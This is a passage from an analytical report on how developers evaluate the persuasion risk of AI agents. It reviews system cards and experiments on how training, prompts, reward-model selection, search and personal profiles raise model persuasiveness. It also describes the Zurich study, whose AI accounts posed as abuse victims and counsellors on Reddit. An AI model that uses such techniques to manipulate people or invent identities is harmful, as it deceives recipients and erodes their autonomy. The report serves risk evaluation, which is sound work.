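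The gain on the proxy task may have little to do with Operator being an agent. Operator scored 20% with ordinary prompts, almost the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI lists no result for GPT-4o with the detailed prompts, which might have raised its score too. To measure what an agent adds, a developer has to put the same effort into getting the best performance from both systems.

OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and Operator Low for autonomy, even though many of their scores differed. For example, GPT-4o's 86% on creating a Bitcoin wallet would have been a poor prediction of Operator's much lower score. OpenAI believes a system needs to do well on all three of its main tasks to act autonomously in the real world. Operator did well at renting a processor but failed every run of the other two, setting up a more secure proxy and running Mistral 7B as a service.

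The drop in most of the table's scores is a poor reason to expect Operator to be less persuasive than GPT-4o. Many of its failures came from misreading random-looking text, such as wallet addresses, API keys and DNA sequences, which it read off the screen instead of copying and pasting. Ordinary prose is much easier to read and type. In one of the biology tasks, Operator reached the right page of a genome database in all ten runs and then made mistakes reading out the sequence. In another, it reached the upload page on a DNA supplier's website every time. An agent that sends messages needs to find pages and fill in forms, and Operator was already fairly good at both.

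OpenAI could have adapted a persuasion test as well. For instance, it could have had GPT-4o and Operator write to similar volunteers about the same topics, with Operator also able to search the web and send its messages by email. It could then have compared how much the volunteers' opinions changed. This would have shown whether the effect per contact was similar, though it wouldn't have measured a whole influence campaign.

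Medium was probably still the right rating for Operator, mainly because the Medium band is so wide. OpenAI also doesn't describe training Operator to persuade, and only a limited group of users had access at first. OpenAI's argument about browsing adds little support for the rating.

### Deep research, tested without its browser

A month after Operator's release, OpenAI did test an agent, deep research, for persuasion. Deep research searches the web in many steps and writes reports with citations. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, a reasoning model, and trained it on browsing tasks to search, click, scroll and read files.

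In MakeMePay, the con-artist game, deep research received a payment in 36% of conversations. If its 21% share of the money was measured in the same runs, the average payment it received was about $58, compared with under $37 for GPT-4.5. In MakeMeSay, deep research won 24% of conversations, fewer than GPT-4o.

These scores don't measure what browsing adds to persuasion, because OpenAI switched browsing off for both games. It explained that they are "conversation based" and don't require outside information. That is true of the games, since the victim in MakeMePay is a language model and there is nothing about it to look up. But a con artist who knows a human victim's name, employer and relatives can write a much more convincing message.

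In the privacy section of the same card, OpenAI warns about this kind of information gathering, because deep research can make it easier to assemble personal details from many websites, which somebody could then misuse. On a set of questions about people, it answered 86% correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. One outside tester used it to find the social media and communication channels of a group that had promoted violence. OpenAI therefore had evidence that deep research could find out about people and locate an audience, but the persuasion tests it reports used neither ability.

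OpenAI did leave the browser on for many tests in other categories. On 350 virology questions whose answers were not online, browsing improved deep research's score by providing useful background information. Browsing could also make a model more convincing in an argument about housing policy, for example, by helping it find better local statistics.

For the two games, OpenAI reports results only for models with the safety training they had at release. It reasons that because the models don't refuse to play, the released versions should already show the most they can do. But OpenAI also says that safety measures may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in MakeMePay. A model could agree to play a con artist and still use gentler methods than it would have without the training. If deep research did so, 36% is too low an estimate of what it could do without safety training.

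OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion. Besides the test results, it mentioned that deep research needs a lot of computing power, responds slowly and has low usage limits. Anyone planning a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. These points are relevant because they concern the number of contacts, which the Operator card leaves out of its argument about persuasion.

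However, price, speed and usage limits are facts about the product as it was in February 2025. OpenAI could raise the limits or cut the price without changing the model, which would weaken this part of the case for Medium. Another agent couldn't be given the same rating on these grounds, since it might be cheaper or faster. Price and speed also matter much less when there are only a few targets, because someone who wants to win over one official or defraud one company can wait for a well-researched letter.

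In the same section of the card, OpenAI first admitted that real-world risk also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, a point it repeated in the GPT-4.5 card. This undermines an agent's rating more than a chatbot's, because an agent with a browser and an email account could change all three by looking up a recipient, sending the message itself and writing again the following week.

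### Agents with no persuasion rating

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, and described the change in an addendum to o3's system card (OpenAI, 2025). The new version inherited o3's ratings of "Below High" for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Although a different model now wrote Operator's messages, no new persuasion rating replaced the old Medium, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April.

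For the remaining categories, OpenAI had a better argument than in January. It said o3 Operator had received minimal training beyond o3's own, including data on confirmations, refusals and company policy, and had no direct access to a coding environment. It also tested the agent on biology, where it did worse than o3. This check works well because "Below High" is an upper limit, so if o3 is under it, an agent that scores lower is too.

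A developer could make the same check for persuasion, as long as the agent could use its tools in the test. Otherwise the agent and its base model might get similar scores even if the tools make the agent more persuasive in practice.

OpenAI kept some protections against manipulation in the product. It lists monitoring for deceptive and fraudulent activity, and usage limits that restrict the number of contacts to prevent large-scale abuse.

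ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with deep research's multi-step search. It could also run code and connect to a user's accounts, such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of the agent itself in all three remaining categories. The agent performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and no better on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. In biology, OpenAI saw a small improvement over models that had already been close to the High threshold, and as a precaution it decided to treat the agent as High.

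Part of the evidence came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, which gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On tasks that gained little from combining several sources, the agent performed roughly as well as o3. So the same tools increased ability in one area and made little difference in another. The hacking results alone would have suggested that o3's ratings transferred to the agent.

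The agent's behaviour also appeared to change during some of SecureBio's tests, a problem that testers of ordinary models rarely have. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of carrying out a long chain of searches and code, and it scored below o3. Even a direct test of an agent can therefore go out of date quickly if the developer changes how the agent works.

The card contains no persuasion test or rating, although the agent could read a user's files and write to other people. OpenAI did test whether the agent asks for confirmation before sending high-stakes messages, and the agent asked 99.9% of the time. Asking for confirmation protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect recipients when the user wants to send a manipulative message.

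In October 2025, Google released an agent model that it had built by training Gemini 2.5 Pro further to control browsers and apps, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025). For general safety, Google DeepMind relied on the evaluations it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It considered the agent "not in scope" for a severe-risk assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework, because people could use the model only through a tool that operates browser and mobile interfaces.

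OpenAI had argued that Operator's persuasion risk was the same as GPT-4o's. Google DeepMind made the stronger claim that the restriction made an assessment unnecessary. That may be defensible for machine-learning research, where lacking a coding environment is an important limitation. It is much less convincing for persuasion, since people read email, social media posts and product reviews in a browser. Google DeepMind lists entering text into fields among the model's uses, and sending communications on a user's behalf among the actions that need confirmation.

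Google DeepMind (2025) had added harmful manipulation to the same framework 15 days before the card appeared. The new level may also not fit agents well. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as covering models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour in "direct human-AI interactions". A person who receives an email from an acquaintance's account may not know that an agent wrote and sent it, and it is unclear whether the email counts as a direct interaction.

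The performance results in the card show another difficulty with rating agents. On WebVoyager, a set of website tasks such as booking flights and finding recipes, OpenAI's computer-using model scored 87.0% on the official leaderboard, but only 61.0% when Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, ran the test. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use fell from 88.9% to 79.9%. Google DeepMind notes that such tests are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. If scores can change this much with the test setup, a persuasion rating for an agent would have to state which setup it applies to.

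### Computer use built into general models

Operator and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were specialised models, separate from the ones people chatted with. Newer general models can operate a computer themselves. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, notes that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash support computer use without a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with native computer use. By September, OpenAI was promoting its new model's ability to use a person's computer, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

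Testers and users now use the same general model, with no extra training in computer use between the test and the product. This removes one obstacle to applying the model's rating to the agent, but the prompt, tools, interaction mode and audience can still differ.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation and concluded that it had not reached the level set in the company's framework, a level Google calls exploratory. The same model can operate a browser, so the conclusion appears to cover Gemini 3 Pro as an agent too. But the people in Google's study only chatted with it. Google's analysis of the risk considers models "if integrated into AI systems", so the company included agents in its definition of the problem but not in its experiment.

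Developers' documents for new general models also refer back to those for earlier ones. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the approach to safety evaluation, although it gives its own results for some of the tests. Readers may therefore need several documents to learn how Google DeepMind evaluated a new model.

OpenAI's framework has no persuasion category for rating new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the model as High for biological and chemical threats and for cybersecurity, and as below High for AI self-improvement. In other safety tests that come closer to persuasion, OpenAI ran long conversations between the model and simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and counted how many of the model's replies followed OpenAI's policies. Emotional reliance is relevant because OpenAI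 had seen it in real influence operations. But these tests measure only whether replies follow the policies, and a model could follow them all and still be very good at changing people's minds.

GPT-5.4 also differs from Operator in how it asks for permission. OpenAI had trained a single confirmation policy into its earlier computer-use models. With GPT-5.4, it lets developers write their own policies but keeps its own rules for high-risk actions. Two agents built on GPT-5.4 might therefore differ in how often they let a person see a message before sending it. Any persuasion rating OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 would have to apply to both agents.

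More recent safety tests look at what a model does as well as what it says. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI put Astra in difficult scenarios where it could take actions, including chats with connected plugins, and judged whether those actions were safe. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, more safely than its predecessor. This is evidence about whether Astra agrees to help a fraudster, but it doesn't measure how many people the fraud would deceive.

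Built-in computer use ought to make persuasion tests of agents easier, because a developer no longer has to wait for a separate agent model and could run its usual study with the browser switched on for half of the participants. But it also removes an occasion for testing. When OpenAI launched Operator as a separate model, it had to say at least something about the model's persuasion risk. Today a company or an outside developer can put a new scaffold around a model months after its safety tests. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI repeats its warning that a different scaffold could bring out behaviour its tests did not find.

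OpenAI released its newest agents in this way. On September 29, 2026, nearly four weeks after publishing the Astra card, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The appendix describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities, much as OpenAI earlier described Operator as GPT-4o plus browsing. Even if dots have no capability that Astra lacked, they could contact the same person many times over several weeks. The persuasion studies of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro gave each participant only a single article, audio clip or conversation.

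## How far training and prompting change one model's persuasiveness

To turn a language model into an agent, developers usually train it further and write new instructions for it. Either change could make the model more or less persuasive, even before it uses any tools. OpenAI didn't report how training in computer use affected Operator's persuasiveness, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied a model's training or prompt and measured people's opinions.

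The largest study of how training and prompting change a model's persuasiveness, by Hackenburg and colleagues, looked at political persuasion. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They randomly assigned models, prompts and training methods to estimate how much each affected the shift in participants' attitudes.

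The table shows how many points each change added to the attitude shift. The average set-up in the study produced a shift of 9.4 points.

| Change | Added shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Choosing the best of several replies, Llama models | 2.32 |
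| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

### Model size and the developer's own training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the estimated computation used in its first round of training, and found that larger models were more persuasive. To check that this wasn't due to differences in later training, they gave the same training in conversation to open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Among these models, ten times the computation added 1.83 points to persuasiveness.

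Scale made little visible difference among commercial models, which companies train further in different and undisclosed ways. Ten times the computation was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of -1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), although both are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted people by 8.62 points. Judging by the trend for scale, a developer would need more than 100 times the computation to match the gain from OpenAI's update.

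This comparison is the closest the study comes to an agent's situation. A developer trained a model further, for reasons outsiders can't see, and its persuasive effect rose by more than a third. But the comparison covers only one pair of versions, and another update might have left the model's persuasiveness unchanged or reduced it.

### Imitation and reward-model selection

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The trained models were hardly more persuasive than before. One possible reason is that some participants were easy to persuade, so the models learned to copy ordinary arguments that had happened to produce large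 shifts in opinion.

The other method used a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's output. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known changes in the person's belief, so that it could predict the effect of a reply from the conversation so far. For each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

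Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That concern is reasonable, but the small model relied on a separate reward model to select its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Anyone copying the method would need similar data, or a reward model from someone who had it.

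Reward-model selection is software that generates several replies with the persuading model and discards most of them, so this report counts it as part of a scaffold. The researchers class it as post-training, meaning training that follows a model's first round. Because it doesn't change the persuading model's weights, they could also use it on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose weights they didn't have. An outside developer could do the same to a model that already has a persuasion rating.

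Commercial models gained much less from having a reward model choose among their candidate replies. In one experiment their average persuasiveness didn't improve, and in another it rose by 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. They also think the method could work better if the reward model could choose between different persuasive strategies. In their study, all the candidates for a reply came from the same prompt.

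### Prompts, facts and accuracy

Each model received one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described particular strategies. The prompt asking for facts and evidence worked best, and the second-best prompt scored 1.37 points higher than the plain instruction. Two techniques well regarded in campaign research did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by listening to the person's views.

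To find out why, the researchers counted checkable factual claims. Prompts that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, by about 0.30 points per claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their set-ups and 75% among commercial models.

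However, the number of claims can't explain the whole gain. Reward-model selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must have selected for something else too, such as which claim suited the conversation or how the reply was worded.

The most persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, and its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores on a sample. 62% of the claims from GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Reward-model selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage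 points.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make things up, it didn't become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Imitation training made the Llama models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without a clear change in persuasiveness. A developer therefore can't assume that a more truthful agent will be less persuasive.

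Personalisation had a small effect, adding at most a point in every form the researchers tried. They put the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information along with details like age and political party, and gave the same details to the reward model. The information all came from a short survey, though, and an agent with access to someone's email would know far more.

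To estimate the strongest combination, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose set-ups were predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A tester who tried only an average set-up would have seen about three-fifths of the possible effect. That is a serious shortfall in elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, for a persuasion rating meant to reflect the most a model can do.

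The format mattered about as much as any of the training. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than static text for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so an agent that sends someone a single email is using the weaker format. A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion from GPT-4o's conversations remained.

All of these figures come from paid participants. They could leave after two turns and still get their fee, but most stayed much longer, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI system in ordinary life.

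### Adding one training stage at a time

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on imitation in a smaller experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested its writing after each one.

The researchers started with a version of the model that another developer had modified to refuse requests much less often. It still refused an instruction to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it complied. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a persuasion dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other.

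The form of preference optimisation they used compares how much more likely the model has become to write the better argument with how much more likely it has become to write the worse one. Training pushes the difference between the two, measured in logarithms, towards a fixed target. If the target is 1, for example, the odds of the better argument over the worse one should become about 2.7 times what they were before this stage. The target keeps the preference from growing without limit.

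The 835 participants, all US residents, were randomly divided into five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to traits such as the reader's age, politics and personal values. The neutral texts were the same for everyone.

| Text from | Participants | Average change in agreement |
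|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, plus training on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The study uses its own agreement scale, so its numbers can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' points. Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change from 0.103 to 0.178, or by 73%. People who read the neutral text also moved by 0.056. Subtracting that change leaves a model effect of 0.046 without the training and 0.122 with it, which is more than two and a half times as large.

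Preference optimisation produced no detectable further gain. The uncertainty allows for anything from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06, so a useful improvement is still possible. The researchers built the pairs of arguments from the dataset they had used in the previous stage, which may have left the model little to learn.

Dalmiere and colleagues present the gain from imitation as in line with earlier research, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain. The two results may be compatible because the starting models were so different. Hackenburg's Llama models had already learned to hold a conversation and had a prompt telling them to persuade. Dalmiere's model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which probably weakened its arguments about the penny. Some of the improvement may have come from undoing that damage. The experiment has no group that read texts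 from the original Llama model, so it can't show how much.

It is also puzzling that GPT-4's tailored, deliberately persuasive texts did no better than the neutral ones, since a 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted people by about 7 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The "neutral" texts were one-sentence statements of the position, such as "The penny should stay in circulation", so they may have had some influence themselves, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4's arguments added nothing. GPT-4 may have written cautiously, or the tailoring may have put readers off, but we can't tell which from the study.

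The results also call for caution because Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their plan in advance, and their supplementary analysis doesn't fit their own averages. For people with a middling initial opinion, it puts the model with preference optimisation 0.121 below the model without it, although the two groups' averages are almost equal. The comparisons may be mislabelled. The simple averages are a better guide, and they suggest that further training of a small model can change the effect of its writing considerably, at least when the starting point is poor.

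### The same prompt can help one model and hurt another

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling newer models to use facts does not make all of them more persuasive. They used the same prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results might suggest that it is a simple way to make any model as persuasive as possible.

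Two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants in total. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the facts-and-evidence prompt. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. This measure differs from the average shift on a 0 to 100 scale.

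| Model | Plain prompt | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the facts-and-evidence prompt. A developer who tested only with the facts-and-evidence prompt would have missed almost half of GPT-5's effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive on average across both prompts, and GPT-5 did not stand out.

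There is good evidence that the facts-and-evidence prompt made OpenAI's models less persuasive. The effect appeared in both experiments, and GPT-5 did worse with the prompt on both issues, whichever side it argued. The benefits to other models are less certain. With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive on the minimum wage but slightly less on tuition fees, and the August gains for Claude and Grok were under one point. Gemini 3 did worse by the measure in the table but slightly better on the full five-point scale people had answered on.

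To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 of the conversations for features such as citing sources, asking about the person's situation and suggesting actions like signing a petition. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-5 cited far more sources but also asked fewer personal questions, suggested fewer actions and hedged more. Conversations with more suggested actions had larger shifts, while citing sources made no visible difference.

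These correlations could be misleading. A model may suggest a petition only after a person has begun to agree, in which case the shift led to the suggestion. GPT-5 also became less argumentative with the facts-and-evidence prompt, which by the same correlations should have made it more persuasive. The pattern does show that a prompt aimed at one behaviour can change several others, and these side effects may outweigh the intended effect.

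The finding that citing sources made no difference is hard to reconcile with what Hackenburg and colleagues found about factual claims. The two studies used different models, countries and issues, and a named source isn't the same as a checkable claim. Chen and colleagues covered only two issues, so their figures may not hold for political persuasion in general. But they assigned models and prompts at random within the same experiment, so the country or topic can't explain the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude.

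### An agent trained to browse

A change in training or instructions can greatly change how persuasive a model is. Reward-model selection raised a small model's persuasive effect by about half, and a change of prompt nearly halved GPT-5's. An agent's persuasiveness could differ from its base model's by as much.

In most of these experiments, researchers were trying to make models more persuasive, so they chose examples that had changed people's minds or replies they expected to do so. Training in computer use instead rewards a model for tasks such as reaching the right page or completing a form, and there is no particular reason for that to improve its arguments about the minimum wage. The gains from persuasion training therefore show how much someone could increase persuasiveness deliberately, but they are a poor guide to how much it changes as a side effect of other training.

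The main evidence that training might change persuasiveness by accident is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's update brought a 3.5-point gain, which was a side effect if the update wasn't aimed at persuasion. Computer-use training could also have side effects, making a model either more or less persuasive. Deep research, which OpenAI had trained to browse, scored below GPT-4o in the codeword game, although that game is weak evidence of how well a model persuades people.

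An agent's instructions deserve at least as much attention as its training, because developers change them more often and rarely think of them as affecting persuasion. Suppose a company tells its research agent to support every statement with evidence. This instruction is close to the facts-and-evidence prompt, so based on Chen and colleagues' results, it might make an agent built on GPT-5 much less persuasive and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive. The GPT-5 agent's lower score wouldn't be very reassuring, because a user who wanted to persuade people could ask it to leave out the statistics.

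A developer could measure the effects of training and prompting without giving the agent any tools, by repeating the chat study it ran on the base model. The first repeat would use the agent's weights with the original prompts, and the second would add the agent's instructions. Any difference between the original study and the first repeat would come from the training, and any further difference in the second would come from the instructions. Both repeats would need several prompts, because the most persuasive model can rank last when only one is used.

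## What search tools, personal data and cooperating models add

A developer can build an agent without changing the model's weights, by putting a new scaffold around a model it has already rated. The scaffold could make the model more persuasive by letting it search for evidence during the exchange, by giving it information about the person it is writing to, and by dividing the work among several model calls. One call might plan an argument, another draft it and a third choose between drafts.

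Researchers could measure any of these effects by randomly assigning people to the same model with or without the addition. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for search. OpenAI switched browsing off when it tested deep research, so those tests don't show what search adds.

Researchers have sometimes deliberately excluded scaffolds from their comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. It included only studies in which software design would not drive the result, and the model had personal information about its target in only one of the 12 estimates. This approach is sensible for comparing models with people, but we can learn almost nothing about agents from it.

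### Evidence found during the exchange

Two experiments come close to testing search access. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about debated topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Similar proportions of both groups changed their attitudes, and they reported about the same number of new arguments (2.77 with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine). But this experiment varied the tool people used, so it can't show what happens when the chatbot itself has the search engine.

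The other experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), was about shopping. People chose a sponsored product 22.4% of the time with a search page and 26.8% of the time with a chatbot that only placed sponsored products first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, the share rose to 61.2%. The instructions had a much larger effect than the interface, so a company that gave its model a search tool and instructions to sell at the same time could easily credit the tool with the effect of the instructions.

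There is better evidence on whether facts persuade people, regardless of where the model gets them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models argue with US adults about a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they removed or changed one feature of the exchange at a time. The models still reduced belief when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the replies were half as long. A single tailored message with no conversation also reduced belief. Belief fell substantially less only when the researchers told the model to persuade without factual evidence or arguments.

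The work builds on a 2024 paper in *Science* that the journal has since flagged because the criteria in the paper didn't match those in its analysis code. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers' reanalysis gave results of similar size, and the journal was still evaluating them. The 2026 experiments used new participants, so their main result doesn't depend on the journal's evaluation.

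A search tool could make a model more persuasive by supplying more facts, if facts are what persuade people, but current models already know many facts about familiar topics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten British policy questions. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and replied in under a second, which left little time to search the web. The researchers then slowed the AI to the pace of elite human debaters and limited its messages to about the same length as the debaters' messages. It made about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points.

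Besides changing the number of claims, slowing the AI made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood. Their ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so other differences between the groups could explain part of it.

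On a well-known policy question, then, a browser may add little to what the model learned in training. It could even make an agent less persuasive, if searching slows its replies or makes its claims more cautious. I expect search to help most on topics that the training data covers poorly or not at all, such as last week's vote, a small town's budget or a company's latest accounts.

Better accuracy may not help much either. In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied. A search tool might therefore make an agent more truthful without making it more persuasive. Accuracy could matter more outside a study, where people have more time to check what they read.

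### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested the use of personal data in a badly flawed field experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI's ChangeMyView test draws on. Unlike OpenAI, they posted their replies to real users, who could award a delta to any reply that changed their mind.

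The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. In the personalised version, one model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model received these traits along with the post. In all three versions, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a judge model picked one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

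| Replies from | Information or training | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic version | The post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised version | The post and five inferred traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned version | GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | Not applicable | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

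The personalised version did more than six times as well as human users, a lead of 15.3 percentage points, but the generic version, which had no profile, was already 14.1 points ahead. The profile added only 1.2 points, about 8% of the lead, and even that could be due to chance.

The experiment was also too small to show that profiles don't matter. The team discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts. With groups that small, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if profiles raised the success rate from about 17% to about 30% or more. Detecting a real difference of 1.2 points would have taken around 16,000 posts per group.

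The comparison with human users is weaker still, because the team took the human rate from ordinary comments on the forum rather than from a randomly assigned group. Many of those commenters may have put in little effort. The deleted posts could also have inflated the AI's success rates, if users were more likely to delete a post after an unwelcome reply.

The AI accounts also posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These invented experiences may have won some of the deltas. A chatbot in a normal study can't use them in this way because people know it is an AI.

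The community-aligned version was the only one with extra training, on comments that had changed people's minds, yet it did about half as well as the generic version. This fits the earlier finding that imitating persuasive conversations did little for Llama models. It also shows that two systems in the same scaffold can get very different results.

The study provoked an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. Users had not consented to take part, and the team admitted that it had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The team argued that the topic's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team posted 1,783 comments and falsely told the model in a prompt that users had consented.

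The university's ethics committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, which were not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. It later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The abstract is therefore the main record of the results, and it has no full description of the methods and no data that others could check.

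### Survey profiles and searched histories

Controlled studies of personalisation have had mixed results. Personal data added only 0.43 points in the large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages about topics such as exercise and charitable giving had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones.

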